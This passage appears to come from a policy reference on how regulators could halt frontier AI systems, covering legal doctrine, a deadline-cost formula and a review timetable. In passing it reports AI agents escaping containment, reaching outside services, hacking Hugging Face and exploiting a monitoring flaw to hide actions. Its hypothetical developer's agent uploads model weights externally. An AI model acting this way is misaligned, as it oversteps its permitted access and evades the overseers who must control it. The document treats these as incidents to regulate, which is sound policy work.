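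The government replies that training and operating a model are conduct rather than speech. Training is a computation inside a data centre, and an agent that breaks into a server isn't expressing an opinion. A programmer can read ideas in source code, but nobody can read them in a file of several hundred billion numbers. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop that customers used for prostitution, because the state's reason had nothing to do with books. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

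No court has settled whether an AI model's output or weights count as speech. In 2025, a Florida federal judge declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Anthropic's win in California does little to settle this, because Judge Lin protected the company's public criticism of the department and did not rule on Claude's weights or answers.

The result will probably depend on why the regulator issued the halt. The speech argument is weak against a halt on training or on an agent that hacked someone, and much stronger against a ban on publishing weights because of the content of the model's output. Even then, *Freedman* may not apply if the rule is content-neutral, since the Supreme Court refused to extend it to ordinary park permits in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002). A drafter can give a ban on release a good chance of surviving, whether or not *Freedman* applies,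 by requiring the regulator to take the ban to court itself and prove its case there.

### Making the agency persuade a judge first

Some regulators already need a court order before they can stop anything. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, must sue in district court to get an imminently hazardous product off the market at once. Delay is the obvious worry, as it is with Anthropic's draft bill, but judges can act very quickly when the government asks.

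On June 15, 1971, the government asked a judge to stop *The New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The judge issued a temporary restraining order that day but refused a longer one on June 19. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper on June 30, so the case went through three levels of court in 15 days.

In 1979, the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It obtained a temporary restraining order on March 9 and a preliminary injunction on March 26, then dropped the case in September after a newspaper printed similar information. The case is the closer precedent for model weights because it involved dangerous technical knowledge that nobody could take back once it was published.

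In both cases the first order came fast enough to prevent most of the harm that waiting for a full ruling would have caused. But even a few hours may be too long if a developer is already uploading a model's weights.

The choice also determines who loses when the evidence is uncertain. If the developer challenges an order already in effect, it has to make the strong showing that *Nken* requires, and the judge mostly reviews the agency's reasons. If the agency must go to court before halting the system, it has to convince a judge who finds the facts independently. The government lost the Pentagon Papers case because it failed to justify the restraint. An AI regulator with one alarming, unexplained test result might be refused an injunction but successfully defend the same halt on review if it had issued the order itself. Congress could reduce the risk of refusal by letting the judge approve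 a short halt on adequate evidence and requiring more for a longer one.

US wiretapping law combines the two approaches. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise foreign intelligence surveillance without a judge but must apply to one within seven days, and the surveillance must stop if no judge approves it. The law could likewise let an AI regulator issue a halt at once but require it to then file its evidence in court, with the halt lapsing if it did not. Anthropic spent five days preparing its lawsuits after the designation arrived and waited another ten for the written reasons. If the agency had to file the case, the developer would have the agency's reasons from the start.

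## Setting the deadlines, with a worked timetable

A grounded pilot can expect a first ruling in five working days, while Advanta Bank waited 61 days for one. These figures are of limited use for AI because they don't show how the deadline should change with the danger and the cost of delay. The formula below weighs the daily cost of a mistaken halt against the risk of lifting a justified one too early. It is an illustration made for this reference, and no agency uses it.

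### A formula for the first ruling

Suppose the interim ruling comes T days after the halt begins. The halt is mistaken with probability q, and a mistaken halt costs c a day. If the halt is justified, the reviewer wrongly lifts it with probability e₀·exp(−T/τ), which causes a loss L. Here e₀ is her chance of making that mistake if she rules at once. The Greek letter τ (tau) stands for how slowly the evidence comes in: every τ days, her chance of error falls by about 63%. The expected cost of a deadline of T days is

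q·c·T + (1 − q)·e₀·exp(−T/τ)·L

The cost of waiting grows by the same amount each day, while the expected loss from a wrong ruling shrinks quickly at first and then slowly. The total is lowest when one more day costs exactly as much as it saves. Setting the derivative to zero gives that day:

T* = τ·ln[(1 − q)·e₀·L / (q·c·τ)]

Suppose three halts in ten are mistaken (q = 0.3), a mistaken halt costs $20 million a day, the reviewer would do no better than a coin toss on day 0 (e₀ = 0.5), and τ is three days. If wrongly lifting a halt would cause $1 billion of harm, the expression in brackets is $350 million divided by $18 million, or about 19.4. Its natural logarithm is 2.97, so the best deadline is about 9 days. For $100 billion of harm it is about 23 days.

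| Deadline | Expected cost of waiting | Total if L is $1 billion | Total if L is $100 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day 5 | $30 million | $96 million | $6.6 billion |
| Day 9 | $54 million | $71 million | $1.8 billion |
| Day 15 | $90 million | $92 million | $326 million |
| Day 23 | $138 million | $138 million | $154 million |
| Day 30 | $180 million | $180 million | $182 million |

Making the stake 100 times as large adds only about two weeks, because the reviewer's chance of error shrinks by the same proportion every few days. She needs a chance of error 100 times as small to offset the larger stake, and with these inputs that takes 3 × ln(100), or 13.8 days. Each doubling of the stake adds about two days, and each doubling of the daily cost takes about two days off.

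With $1 billion at stake, any deadline from day 7 to day 12 keeps the total expected cost within about 10% of the minimum. A drafter who is unsure of the stake should lean towards the later date, because allowing 9 days when the case needs 23 multiplies the expected cost by about twelve, while allowing 23 days when 9 would do roughly doubles it.

The speed at which evidence arrives affects the best deadline much more than the size of the stake does. If τ is one day, the best deadline is about 4 days for a $1 billion stake and 9 days for a $100 billion stake. If τ is ten days, those deadlines rise to about 18 and 64 days. A legislature that wants faster review would therefore do well to pay for quicker access to the developer's logs before shortening any deadline.

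### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the possibility that the reviewer upholds a mistaken halt, which she will sometimes do, and the developer then has to wait for the full case. Including it makes little difference to the best date for the first ruling. If her chance of upholding a mistaken halt also starts at one half and falls at the same rate, and an upheld halt lasts until day 60, the best date moves from about day 9 to about day 10.

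It also treats every day of a mistaken halt as equally expensive, but the third week may cost more than the first, because by then customers have signed with a rival and won't come back. If the daily cost rises, the deadline should be earlier.

More seriously, the formula omits the possibility that the evidence never improves. At 23 days, the formula implies that a reviewer facing a justified halt would wrongly lift it about once in 3,900 cases, and nobody judging a technology this new will be that reliable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) supports giving the government power to block models but expects contested judgment calls under any process, given the state of the science. If the reviewer's error rate never falls below 1%, then with $100 billion at stake the expected loss from wrong rulings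 is at least $700 million, however long she takes. She can reduce that loss by lifting the halt only on activities that the regulator could stop again.

### What a pause costs

The guess of $20 million a day may be low for the largest developers. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX under two agreements that will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, or roughly $100 million a day, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's reading of the company's share-offering documents. Ending the agreements takes 90 days' notice, so a developer in Anthropic's position could not avoid these payments during a sixty-day halt.

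A halt would rarely leave all those chips idle, though, because the developer could use many of them to serve customers with an older model or to run permitted experiments. A cost of $20 million a day corresponds to a fifth of the SpaceX capacity going unused, not counting lost sales. If all of it went unused, at $100 million a day, the formula would give a deadline of about 4 days for the $1 billion stake.

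OpenAI and Anthropic held back training three times in the second half of 2026, which provides some evidence from practice.

| Pause | Length | What stopped | What continued |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, announced August 18 | Two weeks | Reinforcement learning (training on scored attempts) for models due for release | Smaller runs and evaluations |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | 11 days | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Attempts to break its own containment |
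| Anthropic, November to January | At least six weeks | Pretraining, the long first stage, of its next model | Other research |

Fortune reports that the August pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI had committed in its own policy to pause if a model reached a "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk, and it judged that its unreleased Astra model had reached that level. OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays" but gave no figure.

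*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling his company's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Modelling by Lifland's group suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The two views are compatible because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can lose six weeks on one product but very little time on the underlying technology.

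Halting internal use may delay research more than halting pretraining. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Lifland's group estimates that if it did this throughout the period of fastest progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. That estimate covers a wait for every new model, so it doesn't directly show how much a single halt would delay research. But it suggests that a regulator worried about delaying research should review a halt on internal use faster than a halt on pretraining.

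Investors did not seem alarmed by the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, but they may have risen because Amodei published his proposals for legislation the same day. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have moved its chips to later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay set the company back less than its length suggests. A developer halted without warning would probably lose more than a company that can pick a convenient month to pause.

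OpenAI's September pause also provides some evidence about τ. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, and resumed training on October 1, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A developer with full access to its own systems therefore needed 11 days to find and fix the flaws that concerned it. A reviewer doesn't have to fix anything, but she starts out knowing much less. On this thin evidence, a τ of three days is plausible but somewhat optimistic.

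The stake depends partly on how quickly the regulator can restore a halt that a reviewer lifted by mistake. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system behind the company's 35-second stop, which also halts model output if the system goes down. But a fast stop lowers the stake only if someone is ready to use it, because the 35 seconds start only when someone decides to intervene. On September 20 an alert fired about 12 minutes after an agent first reached an outside chatbot, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*.

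### From hour 0 to day 60

The timetable below counts calendar days because a halt costs the developer money at weekends too. The count starts when a named contact at the developer confirms receipt of the order.

| When | Step | Basis for the number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hour 0 | The regulator serves the order with written findings | Nuclear orders must include reasons |
| Hour 3 | The developer confirms that the model has stopped | OpenAI's manual stop took 2.5 hours |
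| Hour 24 | The regulator hands over its evidence file | The formula: each day's delay costs $6 million and improves nothing |
| Day 3 | The developer petitions and supplies its records | Aviation's two days, counted from the evidence file |
| Day 5 | The regulator responds | The FAA's two days |
| Day 7 | The regulator takes any ban on publishing weights to court | The seven-day rule for emergency surveillance |
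| Day 8 | Witnesses testify by video, if the reviewer wants them | Pattison Sand and DND each had a hearing on day 9 |
| Day 10 | Interim ruling | The formula's 9 days and the ten-day trucking limit |
| Day 24 | A judge rules on the publishing ban | 17 days after filing, as in Anthropic's California case, and the formula's 23 days |
| Day 30 | Full hearing, with the decision announced at the end | Aviation |
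| Day 60 | Final decision | Aviation |
| After day 60 | Review by an appeals court | No reliable precedent for a date |

The findings have to arrive with the order because the developer cannot answer an allegation it hasn't read. Anthropic waited 15 days for the government's written reasons in its dispute with the Department of War. The regulator must already have most of the evidence file when it signs the order, so the 24 hours are mainly for copying it and removing secrets. Three hours to stop the model should be enough for systems the developer controls. Stan notes that large models run in data centres around the world, some of which the developer may not control. The order should set a later deadline for those.

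A developer that needs longer than three days can petition later, and the reviewer then has seven days from the petition. On day 10 the reviewer decides about training, internal use and access through the developer's servers, all of which the regulator can stop again. Publishing the weights is irreversible, so that decision waits for a judge on day 24. The developer loses less during this longer wait, since it can still sell access to the model if the reviewer has lifted the rest of the halt. If the judge rejects the ban on publishing, the regulator has 48 hours to ask a higher court to keep it in place.

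Day 30 is the hardest date to justify for AI, because a disputed evaluation may need a retest. The developer should therefore be able to postpone the hearing once, by up to 14 days, which would move the final deadline by the same amount. If the developer wins at the hearing, the halt ends at once, even if the regulator appeals within the agency. If there is no final decision by the deadline, the halt expires unless a court extends it.

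The developer can also go to court at any point to ask for the order to be suspended, since the statute would make the order final on service. Most developers would probably wait for the day 10 ruling, because neither court in Anthropic's dispute ruled that quickly.

### A mistaken halt and a justified one

Both cases use the example of Orvane, the developer whose coding agent uploaded a file to an outside account. As before, the halt on internal use of its model begins on a Monday.

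In the version where the halt is a mistake, the upload contained only test data. On Tuesday Orvane receives the regulator's file and sees that nobody at the regulator has opened the upload. On Thursday it petitions, attaching an intact copy of the upload and the engineer's message to the agent. The regulator could sensibly withdraw the order, but suppose it argues that the agent might have been testing a way out. The engineer testifies the following Tuesday, and on Thursday, day 10, the reviewer finds that the evidence no longer supports the halt and lifts it.

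The halt has cost Orvane $200 million at the formula's daily rate. If the reviewer had been required to accept the regulator's facts as true, as in aviation, Orvane would probably have lost the interim ruling and waited until day 30, at a cost of $600 million.

In the version where the halt is justified, a second upload contained part of the model's weights. The logs that Orvane supplies on day 3 have a forty-minute gap, which the reviewer's technical adviser notices on day 5. The clock stops while Orvane looks for the missing records, which arrive on day 7 and show the second upload. The reviewer upholds the halt on day 12, two days later than planned.

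Orvane then has little reason to fight the case and good reason to repair its containment. If it worked as fast as OpenAI did in September, it could ask the regulator for a retest before the full hearing. A successful retest might end the halt around day 25, without anyone finding that the halt was wrong. Or the halt might never end for this model. Stan reports that OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved in the September incident.

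### The case for a faster clock, and for a slower one

The developer can argue that both guesses behind the 9-day figure favour the regulator and that its lead over rivals is short. If idle computing capacity costs $100 million a day, and AI agents can search the logs fast enough to make τ one day, the formula gives two and a half days for the $1 billion stake. A regulator that can stop a job within a minute also risks less when a reviewer lifts a halt. If the leading US companies are only a few months apart, a company could lose most of its lead to a mistaken halt that lasts until day 60.

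This is a good reason to let the reviewer rule early when the mistake is obvious. It is a weaker reason to shorten the deadline in every case, because the speed of AI agents helps only if the logs are complete and someone checks what the agents report.

The regulator's best argument is that important facts can emerge long after an incident. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' activity since they hacked Hugging Face in July. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to BNN Bloomberg. A reviewer ruling ten days after the July incident would have known only a small part of this. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research also found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators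 had not verified the fixes. If a model can avoid monitoring, a clean log on day 8 is weak evidence that it did nothing unauthorised.

Someone who takes this seriously might set τ at ten days, which gives a deadline of about 18 days for the smaller stake and 64 for the larger. A regulator could also cite the AI Futures Project's estimate to argue that pausing costs less than developers claim. Cutting the daily cost to $2 million and returning τ to three days gives a deadline of about 16 days for the $1 billion stake.

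Day 10 seems right for activities that the regulator can stop again. OpenAI's long review is a reason to let the regulator restore a halt when new facts appear, and to keep the publishing ban longer. It is a weaker reason to leave every developer shut down for a month, since a three-month review would still be unfinished by then.

### The step that breaks first

If Congress shortened this timetable, the reviewer would first lose the time to check evidence between day 3 and day 8. The regulator could still write findings, the developer could still petition, and the reviewer could still rule. But a five-day clock would give her only two days after the petition, and the regulator's response would arrive on the day she had to rule. In Orvane's justified case, her adviser would have found the gap in the logs on the day of the ruling, too late to get the missing records. She would then be under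 pressure to assume that the regulator's alleged facts were true, as aviation judges do.

The safest way to save time at this step is to have outside assessors working inside the company before the order arrives. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the law to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. Assessors who already had accounts and knew the logging system could check for missing records on the day of the order, and the interim ruling might then move to day 7. During a halt, however, they would have to answer to the reviewer, because an assessor who depends on the developer for access has a reason not to report missing records.
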